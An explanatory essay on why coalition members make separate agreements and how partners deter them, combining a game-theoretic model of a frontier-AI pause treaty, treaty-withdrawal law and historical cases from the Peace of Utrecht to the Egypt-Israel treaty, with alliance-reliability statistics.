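# Separate Agreements by Coalition Partners and How to Deter Them

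## What a separate agreement is and why it threatens a joint commitment

A separate agreement is a deal that one coalition member makes without its partners' consent and that ends or weakens its part in something they had promised to do together. A separate peace is such a deal made with the enemy during a war. Prussia made one with France in 1795, and Russia made one with Germany and its allies at Brest-Litovsk in March 1918, eight months before the fighting in the west ended.

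Separate agreements also occur outside war. A coalition, in the broad sense, is any group of states that have promised one another to pursue a goal jointly, in war or under a treaty. Their joint commitment is that promise, for example to fight until all of them agree to stop, to maintain an embargo, or not to build a weapon. A rival or non-member that wants the coalition to fail can make one member an outside offer of territory, money, trade or an end to hostilities in return for leaving. The partners can also give a member side payments of money, technology or access for joining or staying.

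When one member makes a separate agreement, the others lose more than its contribution. An enemy with one less front to fight on can move troops to the remaining front, and states that keep to an arms limit fall behind one that abandons it. The remaining members then get less for the same sacrifice, which gives them more reason to leave, and a member that foresees this may leave first. Because no authority above sovereign states can make them stay, a great deal depends on whether their joint commitment is self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it without being compelled.

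*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition against building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper calls for barriers to withdrawal because, if one country left and raced ahead, others might follow.

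### Five ways a commitment can fail

The word "defection" covers several kinds of conduct that call for different remedies.

A state may never honour its promise. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days to find its larger clusters of AI chips and move them into facilities that inspectors know about. A government that signed and then did nothing in those 120 days would have broken the agreement without ever having complied with it. This could happen without a rival or a bribe, simply because a legislature refused to pass the necessary law. The partners would lose little if they noticed before giving anything up themselves, but they would lose a lot otherwise.

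Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. A state that never joined can do this without breaking any promise, and a member can do it by contributing the least that the agreement allows. In AI, those who hold back could quickly lose their lead. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

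In a secret breach, a member breaks the commitment while pretending to keep it, for example by hiding chips, running undeclared data centres or making false declarations. The member wants the agreement to survive because its gain depends on the others continuing to hold back. Verification, the measures members use to check whether others comply, exists mainly to catch secret breaches. Late detection may be useless, because partners have only a limited response window, the time they have to answer a breach before it gives the violator a decisive gain.

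When a member makes a separate deal openly, its partners already know about it, so better inspection does not help them. Their problem is deciding how to respond and convincing members beforehand that they would follow through. Scher and colleagues state that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For overt violations, they would rely on export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and as a last resort on sabotage or military strikes.

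Real cases can fit more than one of these descriptions. A government that hides chips from the first day has never honoured its promise and is also committing a secret breach. A member that negotiates with a rival in secret and then announces the result has moved from concealment to an open deal.

Lawful withdrawal is harder to classify, since it may not breach the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sets out the relevant rules of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 54 lets a state leave in the way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen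 the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke suggests that this exception might apply to an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories.

A state's exit is not a separate agreement if all its partners consent. Exit under a withdrawal clause is harder to classify, because the partners agreed to the clause years earlier but not to whatever offer led one of them to use it. The usual wording, which Scher and colleagues adopt, allows a state to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the departing state is the first to judge whether its exit is justified. Under many treaties, a member could accept a rival's offer, cite such events, wait out the notice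 period and leave. The AI draft is stricter, because it requires 12 months' notice and the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Partners may still dispute whether a withdrawal was lawful. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Finke reports that the United Nations does not recognise the exit as legitimate, though Scher and colleagues list North Korea among the treaty's former signatories. The weapons programme that followed mattered more for the security of North Korea's neighbours than whether the exit was lawful.

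### The temptation in numbers

A simple game shows why a member might leave an arrangement that it likes. Two sides each choose whether to hold back or advance. If both hold back, each gets C, and if both advance, each gets R. If only one advances, it gets T and the other gets S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > C > R > S.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this game to a pause in frontier AI between two rival powers, with the payoffs below. Side A's payoff is first in each cell.

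| | B restrains itself | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | C, C = 2.5, 2.5 | S, T = 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | T, S = 3.2, 0.6 | R, R = 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers are assumptions and not estimates. Gan, an economist, starts from a country that values its survival at 1 and full control over the technology at a further 4. The two sides share that control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if nobody advances, 20 per cent if one side does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs then follow:

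- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan states that there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control. The order of the payoffs and the reasoning that follows from it deserve more attention than the exact numbers.

Suppose A expects B to hold back. A gets 2.5 by also holding back and 3.2 by advancing, a gain of 0.7. If A instead expects B to advance, holding back brings 0.6 and advancing brings 1.0, a gain of 0.4. Advancing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would have had 2.5 if both had held back as agreed. This can happen even if neither government is malicious or mistaken about the other.

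The game also loosely fits wartime coalitions. Restraint here means refusing to negotiate alone, and T stands for the good terms an enemy may give the first ally to come forward. The game does not fit a state close to collapse, which may prefer even a bad peace to any joint effort still open to it.

One can dispute the order of the payoffs for AI too. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory, because they think the winner of a race to superintelligence would lose along with everyone else. Under Gan's formula, a government would agree with them if it put the chance of catastrophe when one side advances alone above 34 per cent, rather than at 20, and everything else stayed the same. T would then be lower than C, and the government would keep the pause as long as it trusted its partner to do so. It would still advance if it expected its partner to advance, so mutual suspicion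 could ruin the agreement even if neither side was tempted to cheat on a partner that kept the pause.

The bottom of the order also depends on the assumed risks. Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the paper's own scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. With those risks, the leading country would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a rival's breakout, so S ranks above R and the threat to respond is no longer credible.

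Gan's game has no third party, but one is easy to add. Suppose an outsider offers a member something worth 0.2 for advancing. If the member's partner holds back and does not respond, the temptation to advance grows from 0.7 to 0.9. This increase matters when the coalition has only just managed to deter a breach. If a penalty of 0.8 is certain, advancing is worth 2.4 and restraint 2.5. The offer raises the value of advancing to 2.6, so the penalty no longer deters a breach.

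If a member leaves openly and its partner can respond at once, the departing member cannot collect T. Its payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0, so an outsider has to offer more than 1.5 to make leaving worthwhile. This protection depends on trust. If the member thinks its partner is equally likely to stay or leave, and expects to be able to answer a departure in time, staying is worth the average of 2.5 and 1.0, or 1.75. Any offer above 0.75 is then enough. An outsider can therefore reduce the offer it needs to make by first making the member doubt its partner. If the partner cannot or will not respond to the member's departure, the outsider needs to offer nothing, because T alone exceeds C.

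### Compute, training limits and the missing treaty

Training sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Frontier AI training aims to match or exceed the most capable existing systems. It takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. The ban would also cover runs below the frontier, like the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in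 August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. Inspectors can also look for compute, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make.

Compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability over time. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to about a third each year as algorithms improved. If that continued for three years, a training run at a fixed cap would achieve what once took 27 times as much compute. Finke therefore warns that a cap on compute does not by itself pause AI development, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research. In the November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders instead propose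 thresholds based on capability, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts text.

No multilateral treaty limiting frontier AI training is in force as of early December 2026, and the autumn's diplomacy dealt with other matters. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported for the Associated Press that the September summit in Washington produced a channel for AI-related incidents and a plan for further talks, but no major breakthroughs. In mid-November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI), the signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling. They are a coalition of a kind, but one that aims to guard AI technology rather than limit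 its development.

Days later President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition. Trump said at the same gathering that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

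Companies set most of the existing limits on AI training for themselves. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes two that Anthropic announced on 30 November: a delay of at least six weeks before it starts training its next model, and an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic can drop either measure without breaking a promise to any state.

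## How allies have left wars and joint stands by separate deals

For centuries, allies have promised in their treaties not to make a separate peace, and many have broken that promise. The cases below are famous largely because an ally left, so they are weak evidence of how often allies leave. However, they are well documented, and historians can trace what a rival offered, what the partners knew and what the ally lost by leaving.

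### Britain before the Peace of Utrecht, 1711–13

In September 1701 England, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburg emperor formed the Grand Alliance against Louis XIV of France, whose grandson had just inherited Spain. The eighth article of their treaty required all the allies to agree to any peace. They first aimed to keep the French and Spanish crowns apart, win territory for the Habsburgs and gain trade for England and the Dutch. The aims then grew. Portugal joined only after the allies had committed to driving Louis's grandson out of Spain (Thompson 2013).

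By 1710 Britain had a Tory government that wanted to stop paying for the war. Atkinson and Ward write in *The War of the Spanish Succession* that annual spending had risen in ten years from nearly £4 million to nearly £7 million. They also cite an estimate that Britain spent £20 million beyond its agreed share to make up for what its allies failed to supply. In April 1711 the emperor died. His heir was his brother Charles, the allies' candidate for the Spanish throne, so victory would now have joined Spain to Austria. The ministers used this as an argument for peace, but they were already talking to France. In January the Abbé Gaultier, a French priest living in London, had carried word to Paris that the new government wanted a settlement. Louis was willing to negotiate with Britain but not with the Dutch.

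In October 1711 France promised Britain most of what Britain later received at Utrecht, but gave only general assurances about Britain's allies. Britain gained Gibraltar, Minorca, Newfoundland and Acadia from the war. It also won the demolition of the fortress at Dunkirk, French recognition of its Protestant succession and the contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America.

Britain's allies knew about its talks with France before they knew the terms. British ministers told the Dutch in May 1711 that France had made proposals. That summer they secretly sent the poet Matthew Prior to Paris, choosing him because they could disavow him. The articles they eventually showed the allied envoys left out nearly all of Britain's own gains. The Austrian envoy passed these articles to a London newspaper, which printed them in October. By then the ministers had asked Jonathan Swift to write a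 pamphlet to turn Parliament against the allies. Swift predicted how the Dutch would take the news: "we'll make them swallow it with a pox" (quoted in his *English Political Writings 1711–1714*).

Britain's allies in the field knew even less. In May 1712 the Duke of Ormonde, who commanded the British troops in Flanders, received orders not to fight. *The conduct of His Grace the Duke of Ormond*, a pamphlet about his campaign, lists among its subjects the difficulty of keeping those orders from the allied generals. The French commander, Marshal Villars, had heard of them first. On 12 July he wrote to Ormonde about the allies' plans against the fortress of Landrecies. According to the catalogue entry for the letter (The National Archives, *SP 87/7/22*), Villars would oppose the plans with all his forces and was confident that Ormonde would not interfere.

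Four days later Ormonde announced an armistice and ordered his corps to leave. Most of his men were German and Danish troops in British pay, and about 35,000 of them refused to go. The National Archives' *SP 87/7/34* records Ormonde's report to Villars that nearly all the foreign troops had marched off with Prince Eugene, the Austrian commander. Britain stopped their pay. Even with these men, Eugene now faced a larger French army. On 24 July Villars destroyed a Dutch division of 12,000 at Denain and lost barely 500 men. Atkinson and Ward partly blame Eugene's overstretched lines and the Dutch, who had refused to move their main supply depot, so Britain's departure was not the only cause. Within three months France had retaken three fortresses, and Louis offered less than before. The Dutch accepted the Anglo-French terms in December. Charles, now emperor, fought on through 1713 with a much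 smaller army than Villars's, lost Landau and Freiburg, and made peace in 1714.

Britain suffered little for abandoning its allies. The number of ships clearing English ports rose from 3,550 in 1710 to 6,614 in 1714. The ministers fared worse, because the next king, George I, was the Elector of Hanover, one of the allies they had abandoned. Parliament impeached one of the two leading ministers, the Earl of Oxford, and the other, Viscount Bolingbroke, fled to France. According to Thompson, George I's distrust of the Tories was one reason they were kept out of office for so long. Yet in the 1750s British politicians still held up the alliance with Austria and the Dutch as a model.

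### The American preliminary articles, 1782

France entered the American War of Independence through a treaty of alliance with the United States, signed in February 1778. Under Article 8, neither country could conclude "either Truce or Peace with Great Britain, without the formal consent of the other". In June 1781 Congress went further and instructed its peace commissioners to undertake nothing without the French ministers' knowledge and agreement.

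A year later the Americans were close to independence, but France had promised Spain to fight until Spain recovered Gibraltar. France's American allies might have had to keep fighting for a fortress in which they had no stake. In September 1782 John Jay, one of the commissioners, learned that an aide to the French foreign minister, the Comte de Vergennes, had gone quietly to England. Jay suspected that France meant to bargain away American claims to the western lands and the Newfoundland fisheries. He had some grounds for this, since the aide let the British know that France did not support all of those claims. Jay sent his own messenger to London to propose direct negotiations.

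The British prime minister, Lord Shelburne, saw a chance to separate the Americans from France and offered them generous terms. Britain would recognise American independence, accept the Mississippi as the western border and let Americans fish off Newfoundland. The American commissioners promised little in exchange beyond letting creditors collect old debts and having Congress recommend the return of Loyalists' property.

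Benjamin Franklin told Vergennes about the agreement on the evening of 29 November, the day before the commissioners signed it. He later sent a copy that left out a secret article on the border of West Florida. The commissioners had protected themselves by stating in the preamble that the treaty would not be concluded until Britain and France had also agreed on terms. They could therefore argue that they had kept the alliance, though they had plainly ignored their instructions from Congress. When Vergennes protested, Franklin admitted only to a lapse in manners. He added that the British liked to think they had divided the allies, and that he hoped the misunderstanding would stay secret.

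The American deal with Britain weakened France's bargaining position, since Britain had much less to fear from the American army. But France also needed peace for financial reasons, and the deal helped Vergennes persuade Spain to stop insisting on Gibraltar. France and Spain signed their own preliminary terms with Britain in January 1783, and Spain settled for Minorca and the Floridas.

The Americans faced almost no consequences for making a separate deal with Britain. Within weeks, France agreed to lend them another six million livres. Vergennes, the French foreign minister, was angry, but refusing the loan might have pushed the new country towards Britain.

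### Prussia in 1795 and Austria in 1797

In July 1793 Prussia promised Britain that it would not stop fighting revolutionary France except by common consent. Austria made a similar promise in August. By the following winter the Prussian treasury was nearly empty, and King Frederick William II cared more about Poland, which Prussia and Russia had just partitioned for a second time, than about the war.

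Britain tried to keep Prussia in the war with a side payment. In a treaty signed at The Hague in April 1794, Prussia promised an army of 62,400 men. Britain and the Dutch were to pay £50,000 a month, a further £300,000 to get the army ready, and the cost of its bread and fodder. The allies soon quarrelled because Britain wanted the army in the Low Countries, where the French were advancing, while the Prussian commander kept it near the Rhine. A rising in Poland meanwhile drew other Prussian troops east. Britain stopped paying in the autumn, after spending about £1.2 million. The army had hardly served its purpose, and Britain had given Prussia no reason to stay in the war once the money ended.

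France asked for little in the peace it signed with Prussia at Basel on 5 April 1795. French troops would stay in Prussia's lands west of the Rhine until a general peace. If France then kept those lands, a secret article promised Prussia compensation elsewhere in Germany. A second agreement in May made northern Germany neutral. The timing mattered to Prussia as much as the terms. Russia and Austria had agreed in January on a final partition of Poland without consulting Prussia, which was in a poor position to claim a share while it was still at war on the Rhine.

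The other allies had known for months about the negotiations in Basel, though not about the secret article. They had no good way to stop the talks, since Britain had already withdrawn its money and could hardly threaten to do so again. Spain made peace in July and Hesse-Kassel in August, which let France concentrate on Austria.

Austria fought for two more years with the help of a £4.6 million loan that Britain guaranteed. In the spring of 1797 Napoleon Bonaparte's army crossed the Alps from Italy and threatened Vienna, and Austria signed preliminary terms at Leoben in April. In the final treaty, at Campo Formio in October, Austria gave up Belgium and Lombardy and secretly agreed to let France have most of the land west of the Rhine. In return it received Venice and much of Venice's territory, so France's outside offer consisted largely of land from a republic that had been neutral until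 Bonaparte occupied it.

Britain had no part in the terms reached at Leoben, but it had also pursued its own talks with France. It sent an envoy to Paris in 1796 and tried again at Lille in the summer of 1797. Both attempts failed, and Campo Formio left Britain without a major ally on the continent.

Prussia made a separate peace with France in 1795 that lasted eleven years. In 1806 Prussia went to war while its Russian ally was still far away, lost at Jena and Auerstedt, and had to surrender about half its territory the next year. The separate peace contributed to that defeat, but so did Prussia's decision to stay out of the war of 1805, when Austria and Russia were fighting France. Austria was at war with France again by 1799. A dispute over repaying an earlier British loan then delayed the new money Austria needed.

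### The pledge of 1914 and the exits of 1917–18

On 5 September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised "not to conclude peace separately during the present war" and not to demand peace terms without the others' prior agreement. On the opposing side, Germany and Austria-Hungary had promised each other in their 1879 alliance that in a war with Russia they would make peace only together.

The weaker partner on each side looked for a way out of the war. Emperor Karl of Austria-Hungary took the throne in November 1916, when his cities were short of food and his army depended heavily on Germany. He approached France through his wife's brother, Prince Sixtus of Bourbon-Parma, who was serving in the Belgian army. In a letter of March 1917, Karl promised to support France's "just claims" to Alsace-Lorraine, which belonged to Germany. The German government knew that he wanted peace but did not know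 about this promise.

France and Britain were interested but had little to offer him, because they had brought Italy into the war in 1915 by secretly promising it Austrian territory, and the Italian government refused to give up its claim.

Karl's attempt to make peace failed, and its exposure pushed him closer to Germany. In April 1918 the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, published Karl's letter after the Austrian foreign minister publicly claimed that France was the one seeking talks. Karl denied what he had written about Alsace-Lorraine. The next month he travelled to German headquarters and agreed to tie his empire more closely to Germany.

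Russia left the war openly. The Provisional Government that replaced the tsar in March 1917 kept his promise to the allies and launched another offensive in the summer, but it failed and much of the army fell apart. The Bolsheviks took power in November after promising peace. They invited every country at war to negotiate, published the tsar's secret treaties and, when the allies did not join them, signed an armistice with Germany in December. They did not feel bound by the tsar's pledge of 1914, and they also repudiated his debts.

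Germany saw no need to offer Russia generous terms. Leon Trotsky, who led the Russian delegation, refused them in February 1918 and declared the war over anyway. The German army resumed its advance, and Germany then demanded more. At Brest-Litovsk on 3 March, Russia gave up Poland, Finland, Ukraine and the Baltic lands, and with them about a third of the old empire's population. Lenin thought his government would not survive if it kept fighting.

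The allies could not prevent Russia's separate peace with Germany. Germany moved roughly 40 divisions west over the winter and spring, though it had to keep about a million men in the east to hold the territory it had taken. It attacked in the west on 21 March 1918, and the danger led Britain and France to accept a single commander. Romania, which could not keep fighting without Russian support, signed a separate peace in May.

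Allied troops landed in Russian ports in 1918, at first largely to try to restore an eastern front, and later helped the Bolsheviks' enemies in the civil war. The victors also left Soviet Russia out of the Paris Peace Conference. But their victory let the Soviet government escape the worst of its separate peace, and it cancelled the treaty of Brest-Litovsk two days after the armistice in the west.

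### The coalition of 1942 and the Axis exits

In March 1940, Britain and France promised each other not to make a separate armistice or peace. In June, with its army beaten, France asked Germany for an armistice. Britain had been willing to release France from the promise if the French fleet sailed to British ports, but the fleet did not. Britain feared that Germany would seize the ships, so on 3 July British warships attacked the fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, killing nearly 1,300 French sailors.

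In the Declaration by United Nations of 1 January 1942, 26 governments each promised "not to make a separate armistice or peace with the enemies". Another 21 had joined by the spring of 1945. None of the three largest members, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, left before Germany surrendered.

The main reason was probably that Germany never made any of them an offer worth taking. Hitler was fighting a war of conquest and extermination in the Soviet Union and showed no interest when Japan urged him to settle with Stalin. German and Soviet agents may have made contact in Stockholm in 1943, but historians disagree about how serious these contacts were. After the invasion of 1941, Stalin also had good reason to doubt any promise from Hitler.

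The partners also made it easier to stay in the alliance. The United States supplied its allies with about $50 billion in goods under the Lend-Lease programme, including about $11 billion to the Soviet Union. In January 1943 President Roosevelt announced that the allies would accept only unconditional surrender. He did so partly to reassure Stalin, who was angry that his partners had not yet landed in France and suspected that they might let Germany and the Soviet Union exhaust each other. The policy also left little for any ally to negotiate alone.

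The coalition still came under strain near the end of the war. In March 1945 American and British officers met an SS general in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy, and refused to let Soviet officers take part. Stalin accused his allies of making a deal behind his back, which Roosevelt angrily denied. A Soviet observer attended when the Germans in Italy signed the surrender in April.

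In May 1945 Hitler's successor, Admiral Dönitz, tried to surrender in the west while his troops went on fighting the Soviet army. The western commanders accepted some local surrenders, but General Eisenhower refused a general surrender that left out the eastern front. He threatened to close his lines to German soldiers fleeing west, and Germany surrendered on every front. By then, a separate peace would have gained the western allies very little.

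Their enemies had made a similar promise on 11 December 1941, when Germany, Italy and Japan agreed not to make an armistice or peace with the United States or Britain except "in complete mutual agreement".

Italy was the first Axis power to break their pledge not to make a separate peace. The Allies landed in Sicily in July 1943, and two weeks later the king dismissed Mussolini and had him arrested. The new prime minister, Marshal Badoglio, announced that the war would continue and then sent a general to Lisbon to negotiate. The Allies demanded surrender but offered to soften their terms according to how much Italy helped against Germany. Italy signed an armistice on 3 September, and the Allies announced it five days later.

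The German leaders did not know the details, but they had never believed Badoglio and had moved troops into Italy over the summer. Within days these troops disarmed most of the Italian army, and Germany sent more than 600,000 Italian soldiers to camps. The king and Badoglio fled Rome without leaving clear orders. The war went on in Italy for another 20 months, although the country's leaders had changed sides largely to avoid this.

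Romania had joined the Axis in November 1940. Its diplomats and opposition leaders had talked with the Allies for months before the Soviet army broke through the front in August 1944. On 23 August King Michael had the dictator, Marshal Antonescu, arrested and ended Romania's war against the Allies. This surprised the German government, and Germany lost most of an army and its main source of crude oil. The armistice promised Romania all or most of northern Transylvania, which it had ceded to Hungary in 1940 under German pressure. In turn, Romania had to pay $300 million in reparations and accept Soviet occupation. Communists soon took control of the government.

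Finland was never a formal member of the Axis, but it fought the Soviet Union beside Germany. In June 1944 it badly needed weapons, and in return Germany asked for a promise not to make a separate peace. President Risto Ryti gave it in a letter written in his own name. The German weapons helped stop the Soviet offensive. In August Ryti resigned, and his successor, Marshal Mannerheim, told Germany that the letter did not bind him. Under the armistice of 19 September, Finland lost territory, owed the Soviet Union goods worth $300 million and had to drive out the German troops still in the north, who burned much of Lapland as they withdrew. Finland nevertheless kept its elected government and avoided a Soviet occupation, so on balance Ryti's promise gave it valuable time.

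### Egypt's peace with Israel, 1979

Coalitions can also break in this way outside a declared campaign. In 1950 the Arab League's council barred members from making a separate peace with Israel and resolved that any state that did so would lose its membership. After Israel defeated Egypt, Syria and Jordan in 1967, Arab leaders meeting in Khartoum agreed on "no peace with Israel, no recognition of Israel, no negotiations with it". Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together in 1973.

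Egypt mainly wanted to recover the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied in 1967. Israel agreed to return all of it in stages by April 1982. The United States added aid to the deal. In 1979 Congress approved $1.5 billion in loans for American weapons and $300 million in economic aid, on top of existing aid. From the late 1980s the United States gave Egypt $1.3 billion a year in military grants.

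After some secret contacts, President Anwar Sadat pursued Egypt's separate peace with Israel mostly in public. He flew to Jerusalem in November 1977, agreed on a framework at Camp David in September 1978 and signed the treaty in Washington on 26 March 1979. This gave the other Arab governments time to make a counteroffer. During a summit in Baghdad in November 1978, they sent a delegation to Cairo that was reportedly ready to offer Egypt $5 billion a year for ten years. Sadat refused to meet the delegation. The money could not have returned Sinai to Egypt, and by then he had staked his position on the American offer.

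The treaty also overrode Egypt's older promises where they conflicted with it, because Article VI gave its obligations priority over any others that the two countries had. Syria could no longer plan a war on two fronts. When Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, less than two months after leaving Sinai, the Egyptian army stayed out. Sadat had agreed to a framework for Palestinian self-government at Camp David, partly to answer the charge that he was acting alone, but it was never carried out.

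Five days after Egypt signed its peace treaty with Israel, the other members of the Arab League suspended it, decided to move the League's headquarters from Cairo to Tunis and agreed to cut off aid. Most of them also cut diplomatic ties. These penalties hurt, but American aid replaced much of the lost money, and many Egyptians kept working in the Gulf and sending their wages home. Islamist soldiers whose grievances included the treaty killed President Sadat in October 1981. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, kept the treaty. Arab governments gradually came to need Egypt again, especially during Iraq's war with Iran, and the League readmitted it in 1989.

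### What drove members out

Four pressures recur in these cases, though in different strengths. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Leaver | Exhaustion | Diverging aims | Outside offer | Fear of being last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1711–13 | Costs high, army winning | Strong | Generous | Slight |
| United States, 1782 | Moderate | Strong | Generous | Strong |
| Prussia, 1795 | Treasury nearly empty | Strong | Generous | Mainly over Poland |
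| Austria, 1797 | Army beaten | Moderate | Venice, for heavy losses | Strong |
| Russia, 1918 | Near collapse | Strong after November 1917 | Harsh | Slight |
| Italy, Romania and Finland, 1943–44 | Defeat close | Strong by the end | Harsh, but better than conquest | Strong |
| Egypt, 1979 | Moderate | Strong | Generous | Slight |

Allies that left a war only because they were exhausted got the worst deals. By 1918, Russia could no longer threaten Germany and accepted almost any terms. Enemies made their best offers to allies that could still do them a lot of harm. France had more to gain from a separate peace with Britain in 1711 than Germany had from one with Russia. A coalition that watches only its weakest member may therefore miss the one most likely to receive a tempting offer.

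Nearly every state that left also had different aims from its partners by the time it did so. These differences often arose during the war, as they did when the emperor died in 1711 or when American independence came within reach. Wolford, in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, argues that the costs and risks of a war fall unevenly on coalition partners, so a state that wants their help has to compensate them. The British subsidy to Prussia was such compensation, but it paid for soldiers and did not address Prussia's interests in Poland. The Arab offer to Egypt came late and could not include Sinai. The United States had an easier task in 1942 because its partners already wanted to defeat Germany and mainly needed the means.

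One ally's departure can lead to others, because allies may fear being the last to leave. Savoy left an earlier alliance against Louis XIV in 1696, when he offered to return the fortress of Pinerolo and give up another at Casale. Thompson describes how this exposed Spanish and Austrian troops in Italy, who had to accept a truce that freed French forces for other fronts. William III of England then decided to settle, British and Dutch money stopped, and the emperor had to make peace too. The emperor's fear of being last was justified, both then and in 1713. The Americans had less reason for it, since their French ally needed peace almost as much as they did, and the suspicion Jay acted on was only partly right.

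Better information would have changed some of these outcomes but not most. The allies in Flanders could have planned differently if they had known Ormonde's orders. In most of the other cases, the partners knew or strongly suspected that a member was negotiating, but they lacked a better offer or a penalty they were willing to impose. Members that left were punished most harshly when their former partners had troops within reach, as Italy was in 1943. Strong members usually faced little punishment because their former partners still needed them. France lent the Americans more money within weeks, and the Arab League readmitted Egypt after ten years with its peace treaty intact.

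## How often allies break commitments and what predicts it

Political scientists measure how often allies break their promises by taking a list of past wars, working out which alliance treaties each war should have triggered, and checking whether the allies did what they had promised. Their estimates of the share of promises kept range from 23 to 75 per cent, largely because they read the treaties differently and include different wars.

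### Estimates since 1980

In one of the first counts, made in 1980, Alan Sabrosky found that states joined their allies' wars in 27 per cent of cases between 1816 and 1965. That same year, Randolph Siverson and Joel King arrived at 23 per cent.

Many alliances do not oblige anyone to fight, as Storm (2023) points out in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Members of a defence pact promise to help a member that is attacked, and members of an offence pact promise to join a member in attacking someone else. Members of a neutrality pact promise only to stay out of each other's wars. A non-aggression pact commits members not to attack each other, and a consultation pact commits them to talk in a crisis. Sabrosky's method did not count a state as reliable if it promised neutrality and stayed neutral.

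*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) found that allies kept 74.5 per cent of their promises between 1816 and 1945. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) again put the figure at about 75 per cent. For the 2000 paper, Leeds, Long and Mitchell read the treaty texts to determine what each ally had promised and whether the treaty covered the war at all. They counted a promise as kept if the ally fought beside its partner or stayed neutral, as promised, and as broken if it fought against its partner or withheld promised help. Storm gives a later example of why a treaty's coverage matters. In the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, the United States had promised to act only against communist aggression, so that treaty did not oblige it to defend Pakistan against India in 1971.

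Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, used similar rules but updated the data and extended them to 2003. They found a lower share of promises kept, 50 per cent. Allies kept 66 per cent of their promises before 1945 but only 22 per cent afterwards. The rate also varied by type of promise, from 78 per cent for neutrality and 74 per cent for offensive promises to 41 per cent for defensive promises and 37 per cent for promises not to attack.

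These percentages come from few cases. Storm counts 59 tests of defence alliances in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 onwards, and reports that allies passed 13.95 per cent of the later tests, which is six. The overall rate for defence pacts then implies that they passed 36 of the 59 earlier tests, or 61 per cent. Reclassifying five of the later failures as passes would almost double the later rate.

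Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) give the newest estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* They find that allies honored their commitments in about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered over two hundred years. They also find that reliability was lower after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, but they trace the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

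| Study | Wars covered | What counted as keeping the promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Joining an ally's war | 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1945 | Doing what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required | 50% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Fulfilling the treaty, under several coding rules | About two-thirds |

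The estimate rose from 27 to 74.5 per cent mainly because researchers read what the treaties required. It later fell to 50 per cent, partly because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's revised data lower the rate for the years before 1945 by about eight points. The poor record after 1945 accounts for the rest of the drop.

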